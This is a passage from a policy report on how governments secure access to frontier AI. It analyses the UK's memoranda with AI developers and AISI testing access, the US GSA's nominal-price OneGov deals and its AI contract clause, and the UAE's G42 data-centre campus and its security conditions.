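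If the purpose of sharing AI is to improve people's lives, an account for every adult does so more directly than a data centre, and it is harder for a government to keep the benefit for itself. But a state that had given up frontier development would also need AI for its hospitals, tax office and cyber defence, and it could not run these on non-transferable personal licences. Maltese users can choose OpenAI or Microsoft, which protects them if one company fails, but both companies are American, so an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could apply to both.

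Estonia's programme comes closer to building public capacity, because it has its own foundation, trained teachers and a locally adapted app. It has also examined its dependence more openly than most. The AI Leap foundation commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which was completed in June 2026 and identified 12 risks. These include a supplier raising prices and burdening the state budget, a service failing and disrupting teaching, and a foreign-controlled app conveying values that conflict with Estonia's own. AI Leap also lists the risk that a domestic alternative, built on Estonian skills and infrastructure, might be worse and less secure than an app on a foreign cloud. Under Forethought's draft treaty or that of Scher and colleagues, Estonia could still use an existing open-weight model for its school app, probably with some loss of quality.

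## The UK's memoranda with AI companies

The UK has published its memoranda with AI companies, whereas Malta has kept its agreement with OpenAI confidential. Between February and December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda with four language model developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses. The texts are short, and readers can check which sentences contain a promise and which only announce talks.

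### Promises and explorations

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the earliest of the four on 13 February. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "are collaborating to explore" how AI could improve citizens' online access to government information and services. They also "intend to deepen" the partnership in areas such as scientific research, start-ups and the supply chain for advanced AI. In the firmest sentence, Anthropic and DSIT "will continue their research collaboration" through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that has tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities since November 2023.

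DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) contains the clearest promise of model access of the four memoranda. Cohere "will provide fellows with access to their latest state-of-the-art models", along with expert support. The fellows are researchers on two government programmes, one for scientists in other fields who want to use AI and one for AI researchers from abroad. The word "latest" specifies which models are covered better than most deals do, because it keeps the promise current as Cohere's models improve. But the promise covers only the fellows, and it sets no volume or end date.

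DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) repeatedly hedges what the collaboration will involve. On infrastructure, it "may include exploring OpenAI's participation in AI Growth Zones", the areas the government has chosen for data centres, so OpenAI could comply without exploring anything. The work with AISI likewise "may include expanding the existing partnership" to add a new programme for sharing technical information.

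The table sorts the main clauses of the four texts.

| Memorandum | Commitments | Intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Research with AISI "will continue" | "Explore the potential" of AI in online public services |
| Cohere, June 2025 | "Will provide fellows with access" to its latest models; "will support" two fellowship programmes | "Explore how AI tools could be used" in government; research with AISI "may include exploring" several areas |
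| OpenAI, July 2025 | "Will collaborate to identify opportunities" for using AI in government and business | "May include exploring" data-centre sites; "may include expanding" work with AISI |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Scientists "will receive priority access" to research tools; AISI gets "priority technical access" to frontier models | "May offer" engineers; "will explore" a Gemini package for government |

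A good test of a commitment in these memoranda is whether an outsider could tell a year later that the company had not kept it. Cohere's promise to the fellows passes, and DeepMind's two promises of priority access more or less pass, but nothing in the OpenAI text does. The word "will" is not a reliable test, because a phrase like "will collaborate to identify opportunities" is grammatically a commitment, but the company could satisfy it by holding two meetings and writing a list.

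### The closing formula

All four memoranda contain almost the same disclaimer. Anthropic's memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", and it does not prejudice future procurement decisions.

The first two terms are usual for a memorandum. Neither side can sue to enforce it, and either can withdraw at any time. The phrase "without prejudice to any binding agreements" means the memorandum does not affect contracts, including any under which DSIT had already bought something from Anthropic.

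The sentence on procurement lets the government buy from other companies and lets the company bid for government contracts. Public bodies generally have to let suppliers compete for their business, so a signed promise to buy from one company would invite a challenge from its rivals. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* noted that the OpenAI memorandum would not stop the government from making a deal for Claude.

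The disclaimer covers the firmly worded sentences as well as the vague ones. If Cohere stopped providing its models, the fellows would have no legal claim, even though the sentence promising them is clear.

### Where the DeepMind text goes further

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the four with a fixed term. It "will remain active for 36 months" from the last signature, until about the end of 2028. The term gives officials a date by which to renew or renegotiate, though the memorandum is non-binding and does not oblige the parties to stay until then. The other three memoranda could fall out of use without anybody noticing.

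The access is also more specific. British scientists get priority access to named tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and the weather-forecasting system WeatherNext. AISI gets "priority technical access" to DeepMind's frontier models and receives information on signs of accelerating AI progress and emerging security risks.

"Priority" is still a weak word, because the memorandum does not specify over whom AISI has priority. It might mean that AISI sees a model before the public, before other governments, or only before other outside researchers. The memorandum also does not specify how long AISI gets with a model or whether it receives a version without the usual safeguards. Testers need such a version to find out what the model can do when someone bypasses those safeguards.

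The language on use in public services is as loose as OpenAI's. DeepMind and Google Cloud "will explore" an offer called Gemini for Government, and DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum.

The DeepMind memorandum also has the longest closing terms. Under these terms, signing will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" Google in any competition for contracts, and the memorandum creates no financial commitments. The company party is Google LLC, not the DeepMind laboratory. This would matter if the promises were enforceable, because Google has far more assets to meet a claim.

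Later memoranda did not follow this model. In June 2026 DSIT signed memoranda with two British-founded companies, ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and Synthesia, which makes AI video. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) continues a research partnership with AISI on whether people can detect artificial voices. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities* (2026) is about skills training, and nearly every clause begins with "intends to" or "explore". Neither memorandum has a fixed term. A June 2025 memorandum with the chip company Nvidia concerns telecommunications networks. The government's page for the DeepMind memorandum listed no amendments as of January 2026, and its page for the OpenAI memorandum listed none as of September 2025.

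### What the companies get

The UK pays nothing under any of the four memoranda and does not promise to buy anything. It also stays free to develop its own AI, and the OpenAI memorandum refers to the government's goal of building "sovereign AI" in the UK.

The companies mostly receive attention from officials, as OpenAI does in Chile. DeepMind also gets a say in which scientific datasets the government should prepare for use by AI, and help with the "practical challenges" of setting up automated laboratories. The Anthropic memorandum mentions British "data assets" as something the two sides might build on, but grants no access to them.

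Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, argued that this attention is valuable. She expected the government to favour start-ups that use OpenAI's technology, since OpenAI would be guiding the work. She also thought that Britain might trade away future AI legislation to stay on good terms with Washington. This second concern is more about politics than the memoranda themselves, which contain no promise of lighter regulation. The first is harder to dismiss. Kirkwood cites a report that the government had not put a separate deal with Google Cloud out to tender because no money was changing hands. A free arrangement can therefore bring a supplier into a department without any competition.

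AISI's testing gives the companies a tangible benefit. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Developers would otherwise have to find these themselves or learn of them from attackers.

### Using a model and testing a model

The memoranda cover both access for public services and access for testing, which would do very different things for a state under a treaty. A ministry that uses a model in a public service needs it every day, in volume, at a predictable price. A testing institute needs a model for a few weeks, preferably before release and with the safeguards off, and needs the developer's engineers to answer questions.

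Access for testing and access for use cannot replace each other. AISI could test every frontier model while the tax office had no right to use any of them. A government could also buy thousands of accounts without knowing what the model would do for a hostile user. A state that had given up frontier development would want both kinds of access, because fewer of its own people would understand such models from having built them.

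Before the Government Digital Service (GDS) launched GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from official guidance, AISI helped check how well the system stood up to possible risks, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

The nearest parallel to AISI's access is in the United States, where the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". This wording is clearer about timing than any of the British texts, but the US memoranda were not legally binding either (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

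The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and continued the testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements, which a spokesperson called "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

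On paper, CAISI and AISI both depend on companies' goodwill. But CAISI, unlike AISI, is part of a department that ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, and companies will presumably consider that when deciding whether to cooperate with it.

### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and described the practice as standing policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

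Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) called the reversal a big win for the UK.

Seventeen days without a new model would inconvenience a ministry that could keep using the previous one, but for a testing institute that can be the whole period when testing is most useful. AISI had typically tested models before their public release. These models were already on sale when Politico's story appeared, so AISI had apparently missed its chance to find problems before release.

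Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI broke its memorandum. Anthropic had promised to continue a research collaboration but had not specified that AISI would see each model before release, and OpenAI had promised even less. The reports name only these two companies, so it is unclear whether DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access" would have protected AISI's access any better. A request from the White House was enough, whereas the Commerce Department had issued a formal directive in June.

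Two months later a parliamentary committee recommended strengthening AISI's position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. A statute would help if a company lost interest in cooperating, but it would help less in a repeat of September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but if the US government then forbade the test, the developer would have to choose between selling in Britain and obeying its own government. Only a promise from the US government would deal with that case.

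### Were the memoranda empty?

From the start, critics called the documents empty. Engadget found the OpenAI memorandum "nebulous and non-committal", and Kirkwood reported that even some ministers had complained about the lack of detail. The obvious defence is that a memorandum is meant to start a working relationship, with contracts and research plans to follow. OpenAI (2025) presented its memorandum as a way to help deliver the government's plan for AI adoption and growth. Later events support this defence in some cases but not in others.

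Of the memoranda, Anthropic's has the strongest claim to have led to a concrete project. In January 2026 DSIT chose the company to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, starting with advice for job seekers. Anthropic called this one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. Its engineers were to work alongside GDS staff so that the government could eventually maintain the system without them. The government would presumably still depend on Anthropic for the model, because the assistant runs on Claude.

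Anthropic won this work through a government selection process (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*), not through the memorandum. But by then it had spent almost a year discussing with DSIT how to bring AI into public services, which may have helped its bid.

GOV.UK Chat may be another result, though the link is less direct. More than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after its quiet release in March 2026. GDS did not name the model's supplier when it announced the launch, but Kirkwood had written in July 2025 that Anthropic's partnership led to its models being used in a new government smartphone app.

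OpenAI's memorandum has produced less. In September 2025 the company announced Stargate UK, which Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* describes as based on the memorandum. The plan was for 8,000 AI chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). Even the larger figure is under a third of the target for Narvik. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. It said "we continue to explore Stargate UK", as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), and it had never committed to more than exploring the project. The AI minister told Parliament that OpenAI has also decided to make London its largest research hub outside the United States (Narayan, 2026, *Government Departments*). It might well have done that without the memorandum,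 given the researchers who already live there.

DeepMind immediately signed a second document, a research memorandum with AISI that provides for shared data and joint publications. The first topics are AI's effects on the economy and how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. DeepMind was due to open its first automated research laboratory in the UK in 2026.

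The defence is weakest on testing, where one might expect it to be strongest, because the memoranda mostly recorded relationships that AISI had built without them. AISI had worked with DeepMind for two years before the December memorandum, and the Anthropic and OpenAI texts both refer to existing partnerships.

Relationships also depend on the people and offices involved. In July 2026, six weeks after the ElevenLabs and Synthesia signings, the prime minister abolished DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI, AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved to the Cabinet Office, and GDS moved to the culture department. The two halves of the Anthropic memorandum, public services and testing, now belong to different ministries. Verdict observed that technology companies had lost their clear point of contact in government and might need time to find the new ones.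 Somebody in the Cabinet Office will still have to ask for access under DeepMind's memorandum, but that agreement should survive the changes better than the rest because the technology secretary signed it on behalf of the Crown and it has more than two years to run.

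## Nominal-price deals with US federal agencies

US federal agencies have bought the same kinds of product under enforceable contracts, unlike the British memoranda, which do not oblige anyone to supply anything. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main civilian purchasing agency, arranged the deals through OneGov, its programme for negotiating software prices for all agencies at once. For a year, agencies paid nominal prices, such as $1 per agency, which were unrelated to the cost of supply. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first offers have now run out, so OneGov also shows what can happen when a very cheap offer of frontier AI ends.

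### How OneGov works

Federal agencies often buy commercial software through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide set of contracts, many of which are held by resellers. One reseller, Carahsoft, offers products from more than 300 companies, and GSA added ChatGPT to Carahsoft's contract in June 2024, according to GAO's *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress and hears companies' protests about federal contracts.

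Before OneGov, each reseller negotiated separately with each agency. Under OneGov, GSA agrees on a price with the software maker, and the reseller's contract then carries that price. OpenAI's $1 offer was therefore a change to the price list of its reseller, Carahsoft, and an agency that wanted it still had to place an order.

### The 2025 offers

GSA announced the first AI offer, from OpenAI, on 6 August 2025. Anthropic and Google followed the same month, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, followed in late September.

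| Supplier | Product | Price per agency | Eligible buyers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | Federal agencies | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | Executive, legislative and judicial branches | Up to one year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Federal agencies | "Through 2026" |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | Federal agencies | 18 months, to March 2027 |

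The offers differed more in their terms than in their prices. OpenAI promised unlimited use of its advanced models only "for an additional 60 day period", and GSA did not publish the limits that applied the rest of the time. Anthropic promised its frontier models "with continuous updates", in GSA's words, which specifies the models covered better than any of OpenAI's national agreements do. Congress and the courts had to approve the Anthropic offer themselves and buy through their own contracts.

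Google's package was the broadest. GSA (2025) listed enterprise search, image and video generation, the research tool NotebookLM and ready-made agents, and federal employees could also build their own agents. The end date was unclear. GSA described the offer as valid through 2026, but Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* advertised the price only until 30 September 2026, the end of the federal fiscal year. An agency that relied on GSA's announcement might therefore have planned on three more months at that price than Carahsoft advertised.

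xAI's price was the lowest and its term the longest, and it promised engineers to help agencies get started. GSA (2025) also described an upgrade path to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher rate limits and closer alignment with federal security standards. The 42-cent version was partly a sample of those. It also named two particular models, which are now more than a year old, and GSA did not promise that later ones would replace them.

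The announcements included few data terms. Claude for Government and Google's cloud products met FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal security programme for cloud services that handle unclassified information. GSA's announcement for OpenAI included no equivalent assurance. OpenAI does not train its models on ChatGPT Enterprise inputs or outputs, but this is its general policy for business customers rather than a concession to the government.

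The dollar deals covered what the opening section calls enterprise seats, and none of the four announcements mentioned an API. Staff could ask a model questions, but the published terms did not let an agency build, for example, a benefits system on one at that price. In October 2026, Anthropic indirectly confirmed that the earlier deal had left out API access when it described a new discount that included its API as the first to apply "across every product surface".

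### Uptake and the Ask Sage protests

By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI offers, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). At a dollar an order, the suppliers would have earned about $120. The 3.4 million figure includes everyone with access, whether or not they used the tools. OpenAI reported just over a million ChatGPT users, including those in state and local governments.

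GSA estimated in September 2026 that the AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice what a year of ChatGPT Enterprise had cost under GSA's earlier contract. The estimate probably counts several products for the same person, at prices few agencies would have paid for their whole staff, so it is better evidence of the size of the discount than of what agencies would otherwise have spent.

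Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells generative AI to the government, tried to have the offers cancelled. It filed a protest against the OpenAI deal on 15 August 2025 and also protested the Anthropic and Google deals. Washington Technology's *Ask Sage protests a third OneGov AI agreement* (2025) reports the company's claims that the products did not meet federal security requirements, that the prices broke the rules on commercial items, that GSA had avoided competition, and that agencies risked becoming locked in to one vendor.

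GAO dismissed the OpenAI protest on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether any of this was true. Because the $1 price was a modification of an existing contract, GAO treated it as contract administration, which it does not review. GAO does review modifications that go beyond the scope of the original contract, but only if the protester was an actual or prospective bidder for that contract. Ask Sage sold its products through Carahsoft, so it was a supplier to the bidder rather than a bidder itself. GAO dismissed the Anthropic protest the same day.

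Under these decisions, a small AI company that sells through a reseller has little chance of challenging a rival's one-dollar price at GAO, even though it may lose customers to that rival. As a result, nobody has ruled on whether the nominal prices were proper.

### Tillipman's argument about leverage

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, set out the fullest case against the deals in a March 2026 paper. She starts from "buying-in", which section 3.501 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, defines as offering a price below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later through contract changes or overpriced follow-on contracts. The FAR does not ban such offers, but it directs officials to seek a price commitment for as much of the programme as is practical and to prevent the supplier from recovering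 its losses through later prices.

The published OneGov terms gave agencies a price for the first year but no commitment on the price for the second. Carahsoft's page for Google stated that customers must renew "at a per user price" but did not name one. Its page for OpenAI said that subscriptions would not renew automatically and that the price would depend on the number of users. For Anthropic, Carahsoft gave only the date access would end.

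The second part of Tillipman's argument is that the deals can make it hard for agencies to change supplier, even if they do not technically tie them to one product. Employees store their projects in a tool and organise their work around it, and the agency may lose the ability to do that work another way. Changing supplier then means undoing months of habit as well as paying for a new licence. She told a webinar in August 2026 that she "would weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account.

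An agency therefore has the most bargaining power before its staff start using the product. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal", she wrote. She recommended that GSA require binding prices for the period after a promotion, limit pilots, track how dependent agencies were becoming, and make suppliers disclose these terms as a condition of joining OneGov.

GSA replies that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Laura Stanton, then acting head of its purchasing arm, also argued that the older system of separate negotiations had itself weakened the government's bargaining position. Both points have some merit. An agency that has run a trial knows who uses the tool and for what, and can refuse to pay for unused services. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected suppliers to bring figures on usage and running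 costs to the renewal talks.

But a supplier can judge from the same usage figures how much the agency would miss the product. Giving more than three million people access for a year is also closer to adoption than to a trial. An agency could have learned most of what it needed to know from a 60-day test in a few offices, with little risk of dependence.

### What replaced the deals

The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offers were all due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI was the first to agree a replacement, on 10 September. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes a 27-month agreement, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028. OpenAI waives its standard licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage, with no minimum spend. The offer also covers state, local and tribal governments, which brings the number of eligible people to about 23 million. It includes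 cheaper access to tools for cyber defenders.

Anthropic first extended its OneGov deal with GSA by one month. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the old price as $1 per user, although GSA had announced it as $1 per agency. On 27 October, four days before the extension ended, Anthropic agreed a 40 per cent discount on Claude Enterprise, Claude for Government and the Claude API. *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (Anthropic, 2026) says there is no minimum spend and gives no end date. GSA agreed to this even though the government had removed Claude from federal use earlier in the year before letting it return.

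Google still charges 47 cents. In September it extended the offer to 15 November, and it later extended it again to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA's website showed the second extension on 17 November, two days after the previous term had expired. xAI's original offer runs until March 2027. So in early December 2026 an agency can choose between two metered services and two nominal-price ones, and both nominal-price offers are due to end within about four months.

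These results support Tillipman only in part. OpenAI and Anthropic did end the dollar price, and agencies learned what would replace it only 20 days before expiry for OpenAI and only after a one-month extension for Anthropic. But GSA still had enough leverage to obtain large discounts, no minimum purchase and, from OpenAI, more than two years of stable terms. Competition is probably the main reason, since an agency unhappy with one supplier's price could try another supplier's product for less than a dollar. A state that depended on a single supplier under a treaty would not have that option.

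The new discounts are also percentages of a list price that the supplier sets. Neither announcement includes a cap on that list price, so the half-price rate could rise during the term. Usage may rise as well. Anthropic reports that use of Claude across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. That growth cost the agencies nothing under a nominal price, but another year like it under metered pricing would multiply the bill by about twenty if the unit price stayed the same.

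### The bill for an agency of 1,000 users

A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user per year under the earlier contract (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*). At that price, an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year, compared with $1 under the 2025 deal.

The cost under the current deal depends on how much the staff use the models. Suppliers measure usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI's announcement gives no token price, so this example assumes an average list price of $5 per million tokens and usage of 2 million tokens per user per month. The agency would then use 24 billion tokens a year.

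| Terms | Licence | Usage | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier contract price | $191,000 | Included in subscription | $191,000 |
| First OneGov deal | $1 | Included, with limits on advanced models | $1 |
| Current deal | $0 (waived) | $60,000 (half price) | $60,000 |
| Current list terms, no discount | $180,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

On these assumptions, the agency pays less than a third of the earlier contract price. Its bill stays below that price as long as average use is under about 6.4 million tokens per user per month. If the discounts ended in December 2028 and nothing else changed, the bill would rise fivefold, from $60,000 to $300,000. That would be a smaller increase than the one from $1, but by then the agency would have used the product for more than three years.

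The average can also be misleading. If 50 of the 1,000 users were programmers whose coding agents each consumed 200 million tokens a month, their use alone would cost $300,000 a year at half price, and the whole agency would pay $357,000. Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester warned of this problem in August 2026 (quoted in Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI offers its government customers spending controls. These keep the agency within its budget, but staff who reach the limit may have to stop using the model until someone finds more money.

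For a treaty, one clear advantage of metered pricing over a dollar a year is that a supplier can afford to keep offering it. But a state would need to know the unit price in advance, or at least the formula for it. A promise of "50 per cent off" is not enough, because it doesn't fix the price being discounted.

### The GSA's AI clause

While agencies were using the dollar deals, GSA was drafting standard conditions for buying AI. It released the first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in March 2026. Under the draft, the government would have owned a wide range of data, including logs and other traces of use, and suppliers could not have used that data to improve their models for anyone else. The draft required open data formats so that agencies could leave a supplier, allowed only American AI systems, and barred suppliers from letting a model refuse lawful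 government requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Its terms would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms.

Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, supported limits on data use and strong exit rights, but thought that GSA had gone from governing a purchase to controlling how companies design their products. For example, she wrote, a company may block some medical or legal questions because it knows the model answers them unreliably. If the government banned those refusals and also required truthful answers, the supplier might be unable to do both, and the draft did not settle who would bear the loss from a wrong answer. She also pointed out that a small firm selling a tool built on Claude would have had to answer for Anthropic's compliance, which it had no practical way to check.

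GSA revised the clause in June, narrowing it to large language models. The new draft required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also protected data that a supplier owned before the contract. After receiving more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the existing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a full rulemaking.

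The final clause applies when the government buys a language model or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It does not cover AI that contractors use only internally. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, sets out several of its main terms:

- The supplier must tell the government within seven days of any material change that makes the model materially more biased, less truthful, less well guarded or worse at its work.
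- The government may test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content".
- The government may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier dealt with the performance problem.
- If the government terminates an order for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs is at most 25 per cent of the value of that order.

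The supplier must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and the clause still takes precedence over the supplier's own terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Accepting that precedence is a considerable concession for companies that normally set their own terms, and OpenAI's partner countries have not publicly obtained anything like it.

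GSA dropped most of the March draft's language on "unbiased AI principles". Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah", which is also the title of Will (2026). Suppliers must now make reasonable efforts to ensure that their models prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still worried that officials could use the test for ideological content to exclude companies whose models they disliked.

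The government signed the dollar deals before these terms were final. OpenAI's September agreement incorporates GSA's AI terms and conditions, but the parties announced it before the final text came out. Contracting officers can choose to add the clause to older contracts.

A treaty could borrow the seven-day notice and the precedence over click-through terms almost word for word. The right to suspend is less useful, because a state that had given up its own AI would mostly worry about the supplier stopping, not about being unable to stop. The liability cap, set at 25 per cent of the order, would need more work. It comes to $15,000 on the example agency's $60,000 order, which might pay for part of a move to another supplier, but only about 12 cents on an order at Google's price. Compensation for a state that loses access would therefore have to depend on the cost of a replacement, especially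 if the original supply was nearly free.

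## The UAE campus: chips, investment and security conditions

The United Arab Emirates has negotiated for the computers that run AI models as well as access to the models, whereas the US federal agencies that bought ChatGPT for a dollar got only accounts. G42, the Emirati AI company whose subsidiary signed with OpenAI in November 2026, is building a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi that American companies will run on American chips. The deal has four parts: a framework between the two governments, US permission to export the chips, G42's contracts to build the site, and the operation of the machines by OpenAI and Oracle. If any one of them fails, the UAE could be left without the AI it expects from the campus.

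### Microsoft's investment in G42

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. In November 2023 the New York Times reported on the company's ties to Chinese firms, including Huawei, a telecoms manufacturer under US sanctions. Weeks later G42 announced that it was dropping its Chinese suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained at the time, "We cannot work with both sides" (Lim, *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, 2024).

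Microsoft (2024) announced the following April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A White House adviser, Tarun Chhabra, welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is a contract between the two companies, which drafted it in consultation with both governments. They have not published the text. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, pieces together its main terms from company statements and press reports. G42 must check its customers' identities and exclude Chinese entities. A joint compliance committee is meant to meet every quarter, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London.

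Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes penalties and an outside tribunal, which is more than OpenAI's partner countries have publicly obtained. But Chavez describes the arbitration clause as a way for Microsoft to seek remedies outside Emirati courts, and it is unclear whether G42 could use it if Microsoft cut off the service. The agreement also seems to cover only systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's data centres.

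Microsoft got its licences faster than G42 did. It built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, and in September 2025 it got permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft uses its chips in the UAE to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers, as well as its own (Microsoft, 2025).

### Official terms and reported terms

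President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025, together with a framework between their governments called the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The main official sources are a US Department of Commerce press release, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), and a short statement two weeks later by the Emirati ambassador in Washington, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). Many of the best-known numbers appear in neither source and come from press reports, which Chavez and Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* summarise.

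| Subject | Official statements, May 2025 | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 5 gigawatts on 10 square miles, with 200 megawatts planned in 2026 | First gigawatt to cost $30 billion |
| Chips | No number | Up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year |
| G42's share | No share; computing power "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" | 20 per cent, or 100,000 chips a year |
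| Investment in the US | "UAE investment into digital infrastructure in the U.S." | An equal investment in the US for each one in the UAE |
| China | Measures to prevent diversion of technology | No Chinese-origin technology or personnel |
| Inspection | Audits and oversight by both governments | Logs of use and US inspection rights |

Chavez describes the chip quota as part of a preliminary agreement whose duration and final quantity were uncertain, so the 500,000 is better treated as a negotiating figure than as a right. The UAE has separately pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. The pledge is official, but it also covers energy and manufacturing, so it can't be used to calculate what the UAE is paying for access to chips.

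The official wording on who may use the campus deserves more attention than the quota. If hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and other approved providers hold all the capacity, an Emirati ministry that wants to use the campus will have to buy from one of them, as a customer in any other country would.

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster. G42 pays for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. As of May 2025, the partners had settled plans for only the first 200 megawatts. Chavez found no equivalent of the Microsoft assurance agreement for Stargate UAE as of October 2025, even though the site would be far larger.

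### The security conditions

The UAE's main concession on security is the Regulated Technology Environment, the regime under which G42 holds controlled American chips. Al Otaiba promised that Emirati organisations would follow physical security and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He compared this with the safeguards on the UAE's civil nuclear programme. The standards include NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for its own computer systems.

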